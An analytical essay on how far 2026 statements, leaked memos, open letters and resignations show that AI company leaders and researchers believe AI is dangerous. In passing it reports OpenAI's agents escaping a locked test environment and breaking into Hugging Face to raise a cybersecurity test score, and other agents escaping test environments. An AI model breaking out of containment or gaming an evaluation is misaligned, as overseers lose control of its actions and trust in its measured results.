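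Amodei's defenders mostly argued about what the government should do. Gregory C. Allen, a senior adviser quoted in TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei publicly apologizes for leaked internal memo* (2026), warned that punishing him over a leaked Slack post would set back Silicon Valley's relations with the national security agencies. The law professor Kimberly Wehle defended some of the memo's claims, arguing that AI could take over decisions that belong to elected officials and judges. Albergotti, who thought Amodei had inflamed the dispute for no good reason, included her argument for balance in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (2026).

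None of them suggested that the memo showed Amodei was faking his concern about military AI. A message in which he told staff that the restrictions were good publicity would have supported that claim, but the leaked text contains nearly the opposite.

### Leaked documents and court documents

Amodei's emails with Michael became public in mid-2026, in one of Anthropic's lawsuits over the designation. Court documents of this kind show the context in which a message was sent. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces the heading of one email, which Amodei sent to Michael at 10:27 on a Sunday night in February, copying Anthropic's head of policy. It opens with his worry that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the legal drafting. Readers can also see Michael's side of the exchange. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026)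 quotes Michael calling the restrictions "just not workable" and Amodei objecting that American law permits domestic surveillance, so a promise to stay within the law would not prevent it.

A leaked memo usually comes without the messages before and after it. Outsiders don't know what employees asked Amodei before he wrote about Gulf money, or whether anyone persuaded him to qualify the memo the next day. The leaker also chooses which document to release. Amodei writes to his staff often, and both messages that Heath found were embarrassing to him. There could be dozens of dull or admirable ones that nobody thought worth sending to a reporter. In a lawsuit each side also chooses which documents to present, but its opponent can respond with the ones it left out.

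The court record contradicts Albergotti's report that anger over the leaked Pentagon memo encouraged the administration to go through with the designation. Hegseth formally made that decision on March 3, a day before The Information published the memo, and the court found nothing to suggest that officials knew of the memo by then. The leak may instead have ended the negotiations. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here", but after the memo appeared, he announced that there was no active negotiation.

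Court documents are more complete than leaks, but they can be less candid. In January Amodei assured Michael that he made his proposals with "tremendous respect and deference" for the department's expertise, but he was negotiating with Michael and had good reason to be polite. The memo, written after the talks had broken down in public, is better evidence of his opinion of the Pentagon than the emails are, though the emails show more reliably what he had asked for.

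### The 2022 memo

Amodei's strongest private statement that AI is dangerous comes from court records. In a 2022 internal memo, he wrote that he saw "a 20 to 30 percent chance" that AGI would lead to "the destruction or permanent stunting of humanity". He added that truly capable AI seemed "more powerful/dangerous than nuclear weapons".

Amodei sounded unsure of the danger in his podcast interview that year, but the memo makes it unlikely that he was much less worried then than he later became. His private estimate in 2022 was close to the 25% he gave Axios in 2025, although the two figures may not refer to quite the same outcomes. He seems mainly to have become more willing to give a number in public.

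In 2022, Anthropic's chief executive expressed this fear more strongly to his colleagues than to the public. If it were only a sales pitch, he should have done the reverse, and Anthropic wasn't yet selling Claude. He still had a reason to stress the danger to his staff, since they had joined a company built around it and a founder wants his staff to feel that their work is urgent. But a much vaguer statement would have served that purpose.

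His public writing is also more hopeful in tone. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei warned against "doomerism", by which he partly meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and wrote that he believed "deeply in our ability to prevail". Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 25% can write that honestly, but a reader of the essay's opening would probably not guess the figure.

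### Writing for readers who might leak

The Information reported that Amodei wrote early memos at OpenAI on computers disconnected from the internet to prevent hacking. At Anthropic he instead posted his thoughts on Slack and trusted employees to keep them confidential. Albergotti traced this habit to the company's days as a small research group, but thought that by 2026 such a memo "would no doubt leak".

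The number of readers alone makes a large difference. If each of *n* employees independently has a probability *p* of passing a memo to a reporter, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each employee has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a given memo, the chance that it leaks is about 10% with 100 employees and about 86% with 2,000. Amodei's memos leaked much less often than that, so the chance per employee must usually have been far lower. But he could hardly have expected employees to be as discreet as usual about a memo that attacked the president on the day the president attacked the company.

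The memo's compliments to Anthropic deserve little weight, because he was rallying his staff after a very bad day and, if he foresaw a leak, also writing partly for the public. The insults deserve more weight, because he is unlikely to have included them for the newspapers. They offended people who had supported him, endangered the talks and forced him to apologise.

His future memos may be less revealing. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by August 2026 he was worried that new employees weren't joining for Anthropic's mission, though the headline goes much further than that. He has already had to apologise for one memo and seems to trust his staff less, so he will probably write the next one expecting reporters to read it.

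## The July 2026 Pacing the Frontier statement

Amodei's memos became public through leaks and lawsuits, but on July 28, 2026, he signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), along with more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies. Its one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, and pacing it means controlling how fast it goes.

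The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that progress would then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, in which case society might need to buy time. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the signers wrote that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

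### An option to slow down later

The signers did not ask anyone to slow down now, though many people thought they had. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) made this mistake in its headline. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, saying that their own top scientists had called for "a pause button" and demanding that the three companies pause. TheZvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reprints his letter. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause".

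The signers also disagree about how much slowing they might eventually want. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world may soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Both could sign because the statement commits them only to having a way to slow down.

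TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* praises this vagueness as a way to attract signers. Nate Soares called the result "softpedaling" and would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, agreed with that sentence but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. At least one signer, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, was much more pessimistic than the text and put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at something like 40%. The wording therefore doesn't reliably show how worried a typical signer is, and it probably understates the fears of the most worried.

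The statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. One signer, a data engineer at Meta, called the break-in "a clear and undeniable warning sign". The break-in probably helped gather signatures, but it can't have inspired the idea, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both published similar proposals in June.

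### Who signed

The statement had 1,134 signers when a GitHub user saved the list on the first day (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total reached 1,273, all verified, on July 30 (Le360, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development*, 2026). It was 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

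The first signers included Amodei and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Chief scientists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao of Meta and John Schulman of Thinking Machines were also among them. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, had signed by August 2. Neither Altman nor Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was on the first day's list.

TheZvi's newsletter quotes Andrew Trask's estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by that evening. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, which gave OpenAI 10,473 employees. If OpenAI had about 4,500, as other reports from 2026 suggest, its share was nearly 8%, close to Anthropic's. The Google figure is also doubtful, because some Google signers work outside DeepMind.

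Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees had not signed by the end of the first evening, though their chief executive had. Some may not have heard of the statement yet, so this is hardly evidence that they disagreed. But it suggests that nobody was pressing them very hard to sign. In November 2023, by contrast, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return. The July signatories were more likely than the OpenAI staff to be expressing their own views.

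Many of the signatories build the models. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of training for Claude, wrote that the models do more of this work every month, and that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society". Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, direct the research that the statement is about. The selection effect that skews evidence from safety researchers is probably much weaker among people who chose to make AI more capable.

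### What the comments reveal

Seventy of the first signers added a public comment, each in a personal capacity. Most express the danger belief, some much more strongly than others. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". But Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and a data scientist at Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely.

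Several signers expressed the belief that current safety work is inadequate. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks, and will eventually meet problems they need more time to solve. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. These comments are more useful than the statement because the signers describe the limits of work they do or know well.

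On priorities, the commenters mostly blamed competition. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that AI companies seem "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". His colleague Swante Scholz came closest to accusing his own employer, writing "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". None of the seventy criticised a named leader or called one dishonest, so the comments contain almost nothing on the trust belief. People who wanted to make that accusation were unlikely to do so on a page that their chief executive might also have signed.

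The commenters are a self-selected group, about 6% of the signers. Some barely supported the request. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather have a researched plan than a sudden reaction to a crisis.

### A letter that two employers endorsed

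OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement on the day it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The next day Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). The statement also matched what the companies had already said. On June 4 Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The following week Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*).

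An employee of either company who signed was therefore publicly agreeing with their employer, which carried very little risk and is very weak evidence of dissent. Nobody could have identified the critics from their signatures, because Amodei and Pachocki signed the same text as Todor Markov, who had called Altman a person of low integrity; Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September; and three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October.

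The 253 signers at Google and Meta had no such endorsement to rely on. Zhao's signature is especially informative because he was calling for caution while his chief executive, Zuckerberg, was calling for access, though the two positions don't strictly conflict. In his comment, Zhao predicted "unprecedented social and safety risks". On the same day, Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

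The statement is stronger evidence of what leaders are willing to affirm. The heads of research at several rival companies agreed on one sentence about losing control of the systems they are building. They signed it by name, whereas communications staff might write a company's official warning. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that such strong agreement among bitter rivals was a warning people ought to heed.

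Their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of separate warnings would be. They signed one text, which at least one of the companies had helped to draft, and they could see who else was signing. A joint admission is also less risky than a lone one, because no company looks more dangerous than its competitors if all of them admit the danger. Signing still carried some risk. Sanders quoted the sentence about losing control back to the companies when he demanded a pause, and executives who didn't believe it would have had good reason not to give a senator a statement he could use against them.

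The statement adds little evidence about what Amodei and Sutskever believe, because both had said in private years earlier that they thought AI was dangerous. It adds more about leaders such as Zhao and Chen, whose private views are not on record.

### Could one company slow down alone?

Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do.

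Geoffrey Irving, the former OpenAI researcher, rejected this description in August. TheZvi quotes him arguing that the situation had become so dangerous that it was irrational for anyone to work on capabilities at a leading AI company. He thought that if one company stopped, the others could stop more easily.

The disagreement can be written as an inequality. Let *d* be the amount by which a company would reduce the probability of a catastrophe if it slowed down alone, *V* the harm a catastrophe would do, and *L* what the company would lose, all by its own estimate. It should slow down alone if

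*d* × *V* > *L*

A company that carries on may think a catastrophe is unlikely. It may also think one is quite likely but judge *d* to be tiny, because its competitors would continue without it. The signers' argument about competitive pressure is a claim that *d* is small and *L* is large. Irving answers that *d* is larger than they suppose, because one company's example would influence the rest. An outsider who sees a company carry on can't tell whether its leaders doubt the danger, doubt their own influence or care too much about *L*.

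Companies can stop for a while on their own. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. This shows that the claim "no company can slow down alone" is too strong, but it doesn't refute the signers, because a short pause after an accident harms a company much less than falling permanently behind.

### The suspicion that pacing serves incumbents

Critics suspect that leading AI companies want rules that would protect them from competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle used the term "Bootlegger and Baptist" for coalitions in which one group supports a rule for profit and another on principle, as bootleggers and Baptists did with bans on selling alcohol. The R Street Institute, a think tank, says that rules backed by such coalitions tend to burden smaller firms and new entrants most.

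Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* makes this accusation against a related proposal by Hassabis, who wanted AI companies to share new models with a standards body up to thirty days before release. It argues that every company would fight over whose release the body held up, and that the larger motive was to hold back Chinese models that anyone can download. A similar motive might lie behind the July statement. The day before it appeared, Amodei had called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China develop such models. If every company slowed equally, the leading companies would keep their lead.

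But a limit on the frontier could have the opposite effect. The companies closest to automating AI research would reach the limit first, and those behind them could catch up. The statement doesn't specify which kind of limit the signers want, so the effect on competition is unknown. Some signers worried about that effect. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown concentrate power in a few hands, but that he was signing because a mechanism invented in a crisis would probably be a bad one.

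The companies also have a legitimate reason for going to the government. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrict competition, may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety even when it would clearly be beneficial. An agreement to slow down would be an obvious target for antitrust enforcement. Schulman nevertheless hoped the companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

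The R Street Institute acknowledges that such alliances "need not be cynical". The best sign of sincerity would again be a leading company slowing down enough to lose its lead, which none has offered to do. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown that went beyond the July statement. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting outside evaluators, but he left limits on the rate of progress to agreements with other companies and governments. He wrote that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which he meant as reassurance but which is also what a critic would expect an incumbent to want.

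### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Five months earlier, in late February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. They urged both companies' leaders to keep refusing to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. Refusing could cost the companies government business. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that the organisers came from outside the companies and had verified every signer as a current employee.

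The February counts come from *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), and the July counts come from the first day's list.

| | "We Will Not Be Divided" (February 28) | *Pacing the Frontier* (July 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the signers addressed | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | US government |
| Immediate cost to employers of agreeing | Possible loss of Pentagon business | None |
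| Signers at OpenAI | 93 | 330 |
| Signers at Google | 573 | 191 |
| Anonymous signers | About half (in Engadget's earlier count) | 24% |

The share of signers who stayed anonymous is a rough measure of how risky employees thought each letter was. About half hid their names in February and about a quarter in July. In 2024, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter hid theirs. People also stay anonymous to avoid attention from strangers, but the order is what one would expect if an employer's approval makes signing feel safer.

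At OpenAI, more than three times as many people signed the letter their employer endorsed as signed the other one. At Google, more people signed the other letter, so employer approval can't be the whole explanation. Surveillance and weapons concern employees well beyond the AI laboratories, and Google's staff had protested about such work before. In 2018 their objections contributed to the company's decision not to renew Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

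The February letter is better evidence about the priority belief, because the signers had little need to urge their leaders to refuse unless they feared that the leaders might give way. They wrote that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They were trying to solve the same coordination problem as the July signers, but started with their own companies. The letter is little evidence for the danger belief, since someone who thinks AI will never escape human control can still object to humans using it for surveillance.

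When most of the early signers joined, signing even this letter did not openly defy OpenAI, since Altman told employees on February 27 that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. But Nolan reported that OpenAI apparently accepted terms in its own agreement with the Pentagon that Anthropic had rejected. By March 10, nearly 900 people had signed the letter.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the agreement. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She objected to how OpenAI had made the decision as well as to the decision itself. Giving up a senior job over a decision her employer had just made is much stronger evidence of disagreement than signing either letter.

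The argument at Google continued into April. More than 560 employees, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers from DeepMind, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. They warned that harmful uses could otherwise happen without employees' knowledge. Google was reportedly close to a deal with the Pentagon by then, so the employees were asking Pichai to give up a contract he seemed to want.

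## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic six weeks after signing the July statement. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time colleagues still at Anthropic publicly replied that he was right about what they believed. Their replies are better evidence of what AI developers believe than his resignation is.

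### His career and the date he left

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o among other projects, and moved to Anthropic in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had moved because Anthropic was known for its safety efforts (interview excerpted in Queally, 2026).

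Coxon announced his resignation in posts on the evening of Tuesday, September 8, 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) dates the posts to late Tuesday, and Axios, writing on Wednesday, placed them "last night". Nolan mistakenly gave the day as Monday. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reported on Wednesday that he had been on the pretraining team "until today", which is a day late.

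Reports also differ on how long he was at Anthropic, which matters more. The headline of *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) refers to three years at "the lab", but those years cover both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he spent only about four months of them at Anthropic. He therefore knew OpenAI's staff much better, and wrote about Anthropic's executives and senior researchers as a newcomer.

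### His claims about AI and his claims about colleagues

In some of his posts, Coxon predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and wrote that no other human activity was as dangerous as developing AI. He had trained AI models himself, and the posts are evidence that he believed the technology was dangerous. They don't show what anyone else at OpenAI or Anthropic thinks.

Coxon's posts about his colleagues bear directly on what they believed, some more than others. The most useful is his claim that he heard executives and senior researchers express fear in private, because he was reporting something he had witnessed. When he wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", he was interpreting their behaviour, and people can fear something they rarely discuss at work.

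His most quoted sentence, that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, is too sweeping. By his own account, many people at OpenAI haven't absorbed the stakes, which would mean that many of the people building AI don't earnestly hold this belief. The word "could" also means that someone who puts the chance at 1% can agree with the sentence.

Coxon named no colleague and described no particular conversation. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he offered no emails, screenshots or examples. She quoted the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company because he had revealed nothing new about what they did. These are fair criticisms of the charge that the companies are irresponsible. They matter less for the claim about what his colleagues believe,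 because the colleagues could confirm or deny it themselves, and some did almost immediately.

Coxon's charge of irresponsibility was also narrow, in that he objected to Anthropic being in the race at all. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He had told the *Journal* that Anthropic's safety efforts were earnest, but that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at many tasks unless governments intervened or the industry slowed down together.

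Coxon's resignation post differs from the one Jan Leike wrote on leaving OpenAI in 2024, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, called Leike's "nearly identical". Leike complained that OpenAI neglected safety and encouraged his colleagues to carry on, so his post is evidence about OpenAI's priorities. Coxon reported no such neglect at Anthropic. He asked researchers at the AI companies whether they should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", and his post is mainly evidence about how people justify continuing when they think the work might kill everyone.

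Coxon also told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped to justify pressing ahead. If he is right, some of his colleagues feared competitors more than the facts supported, though their fear could still have been sincere.

### What Hubinger confirmed

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was "correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He was agreeing with the claim about belief but not with the claim that Anthropic was irresponsible, since he added that he believed it was "trying its best".

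Hubinger's estimate, above 10% within the next decade, also covers a longer period than Coxon's claim. The decade Coxon meant ends in about four years, while Hubinger's runs to 2036. If the risk were exactly 10% over ten years and the same in every year, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. Hubinger gave 10% as a minimum and probably doesn't think the risk is spread evenly, so this isn't his estimate for 2030. But someone could hold his view and think it unlikely that AI will kill everyone this decade.

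In a second post, which Queally reprints, Hubinger wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Many readers who saw only the first post would have missed this distinction.

His most important statement was that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". This expresses a belief that the company's alignment work was inadequate, which he was unusually well placed to judge. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, described the statement as "the person responsible for the work describing its state". It was also a statement against interest, because people who run a research programme usually have reason to make it sound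 promising.

### What Marks and Benton added

Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote that existing methods could "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but that none could robustly align them. "Insofar as there is a plan", he continued, it was to make AI models good enough at alignment that they could align their successors better than people can align today's models. This seems to conflict with Hubinger's statement that there was no plan, but both were probably describing the same situation, in which Anthropic has a general strategy but can't yet say whether or how it will work.

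Marks also claimed that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Some public evidence fits this. Dario Amodei had expressed the same fear in his 2022 memo, and the day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI. But Marks offered no figures, and he wrote about AI developers in general, though he could best observe his own employer.

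Even if Marks is right, the pattern has two possible explanations. Senior people may be more worried because they see unreleased models and know more about the unsolved problems. Or they may be senior because they joined early out of concern about AI, while later recruits may have come for more ordinary reasons. In the second case, their concern would predate their work at the company and would be weak evidence about recent models.

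Marks, who had signed the July statement, wrote that many employees "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the statement's intent. His account goes further than the statement's text, and he can't speak for all of its signers.

A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. The phrase doesn't specify which parts Benton would have changed.

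### Grudges and share prices

People who suspected Coxon of resentment would have suspected the same of the next person to resign. Employees with grievances are more likely to leave, so even ten resignations might only show that ten people were unhappy. Hubinger, Marks and Benton were still employees, with jobs to lose and managers to face. Hubinger defended Anthropic in the same post in which he agreed with Coxon, which someone with a grudge would have been unlikely to do. Marks explained that he stayed because he hoped his research would make extinction less likely, though a month later Yoshua Bengio urged people like him to leave.

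Employees who stayed are more open to the suspicion that they talk about danger to advertise the company, since such talk suits Anthropic's image as the responsible AI company. Nolan reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June for its share sale and was aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Any employee with Anthropic shares stood to gain if investors were impressed.

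Coxon's circumstances suggest that he did not issue his warning for financial gain. He gave up his unvested Anthropic equity, although he could have waited until November and posted the same warning after receiving the shares. He kept equity in OpenAI, Axios reported, so he still had a financial interest in AI. But he also wrote that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", which is an odd proposal from someone trying to raise the value of his OpenAI shares.

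A sceptic therefore needs one explanation for what Coxon wrote, perhaps resentment, and another for what Hubinger wrote, perhaps Anthropic's share price, because neither explanation fits both. It is simpler to suppose that they said the same thing because they had heard the same conversations. Their agreement is strong evidence that people at Anthropic sincerely believe in the danger, but not that the two reached this belief independently, since they had also absorbed the same company culture.

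The marketing explanation is weakest for Hubinger's remark about the missing plan. Hubinger said that AI was dangerous and that Anthropic did not yet know how to control it. With a share sale weeks away, a publicity department would have kept the warning but told investors that Anthropic knew how to control AI.

Coxon did gain a lot of attention. He gave the *Journal* an exclusive interview before he posted, and Gizmodo reported that he was considering a career in independent commentary or at an organisation that audits AI companies. So he wanted an audience, but he could hardly have expected one so large. Forlini counted more than 150 million views of his post within two days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024. In the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert called the resignation "a fairly innocuous event" that reached a public ready to be alarmed.

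The size of the audience doesn't make Coxon more believable. Lichtenberg cited work by Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. True and false claims can both spread this way. Coxon attributed the response mainly to timing, since AI agents had recently escaped from several companies' test environments.

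### Three safety researchers in a company of 5,300

The three colleagues who supported Coxon all do safety research, so the selection effect among safety staff applies to them. Coxon is a partial exception because he worked on making models more capable, but he had chosen Anthropic for its reputation on safety, so he wasn't a typical pretraining researcher. Their statements are good evidence about Anthropic's safety leaders but much weaker evidence about its engineers and sales staff.

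Neither Huamani nor Lichtenberg quoted an Anthropic employee who disagreed with Coxon. An employee who thought the danger was exaggerated would have found it easier to say nothing than to contradict two team leaders, and the company's own position that the danger is real, during a public uproar.

There is some evidence from a wider group. Axios reported that the dozens of people it had been talking with for months inside Anthropic and OpenAI had sounded "increasingly spooked". They were anonymous, and reporters tend to hear from employees who want to talk, but they were not all reacting to Coxon. Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Those questions set no ten-year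 limit, so Hubinger is considerably more worried than the typical respondent.

### How the companies responded

Huamani reported that Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Coxon's testimony doesn't contradict this, since he had never seen the company do otherwise, but he doubted that it could keep to that policy while racing.

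OpenAI's leaders had already partly answered Coxon's criticism of their staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected developers to slow their work voluntarily when he gave his warning the day before, so he had evidently thought about the stakes. Coxon had written only that "many" at OpenAI had not, which is compatible with Pachocki's warning if Marks is right about seniority.

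### Sharma and Hitzig

Two researchers had resigned with public warnings in the same week of February 2026. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week. It noted that the reasons varied but described the common thread as safety staff leaving over ethical concerns.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, announced his resignation on February 9 in a two-page letter with footnotes. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, though newspapers naturally took the phrase as a warning about AI. Business Today (2026) reported that he drew on the poets Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford and argued that humanity's wisdom had to grow as fast as its technical power. Given his job, he very likely worried about AI, but he didn't give an AI catastrophe as his specific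 reason for leaving, and the letter is weak evidence that he thought Anthropic's safety work inadequate.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced a day or two later in a *New York Times* essay that she had resigned over advertising in ChatGPT, as 10News' *AI safety shake-up* confirmed. BBC News quoted her as saying that people tell chatbots about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising based on this information could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. She feared that OpenAI was already eroding its principles "to maximise engagement". Her objection could also apply to a social network. Her resignation is evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but not about whether she or her colleagues expected AI to kill anyone.

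## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, a few weeks after Coxon left Anthropic. Coxon, Sharma and Hitzig, by contrast, had resigned and chosen what to say about it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed three people for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), the newspaper named nobody in its first version and later added the names from anonymous sources.

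### The two accounts

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes OpenAI as saying that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't specify the information or the policies. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

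The researchers replied on October 8 with a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each also posted an explanation on X. According to them, OpenAI gave each a different reason:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing.
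- Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning open to inspection. He says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets.
- Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. She says OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email.

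The Associated Press reported that the three accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. That accusation comes from Balesni's post on X, where he wrote that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests". The joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, is milder. They wrote that they were "immensely proud" to have worked there, and they didn't say why they thought OpenAI had dismissed them. They may have disagreed about the motive or thought a milder letter would do more to persuade the committees.

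### What Korbak could tell METR

OpenAI had let METR and a second organisation, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the break-in, so Korbak's job required him to discuss confidential matters with outsiders. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. The dispute is therefore about whether he told METR more than he was allowed to, or shared information in a way the rules forbade.

OpenAI's statements don't make clear how much METR had to do with the dismissals. Forlini reported that the company did not link them to its communication with METR. But according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said the mishandling of information "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. That implies this work was part of the complaint, so Korbak is probably right about the reason he heard, even if OpenAI had others.

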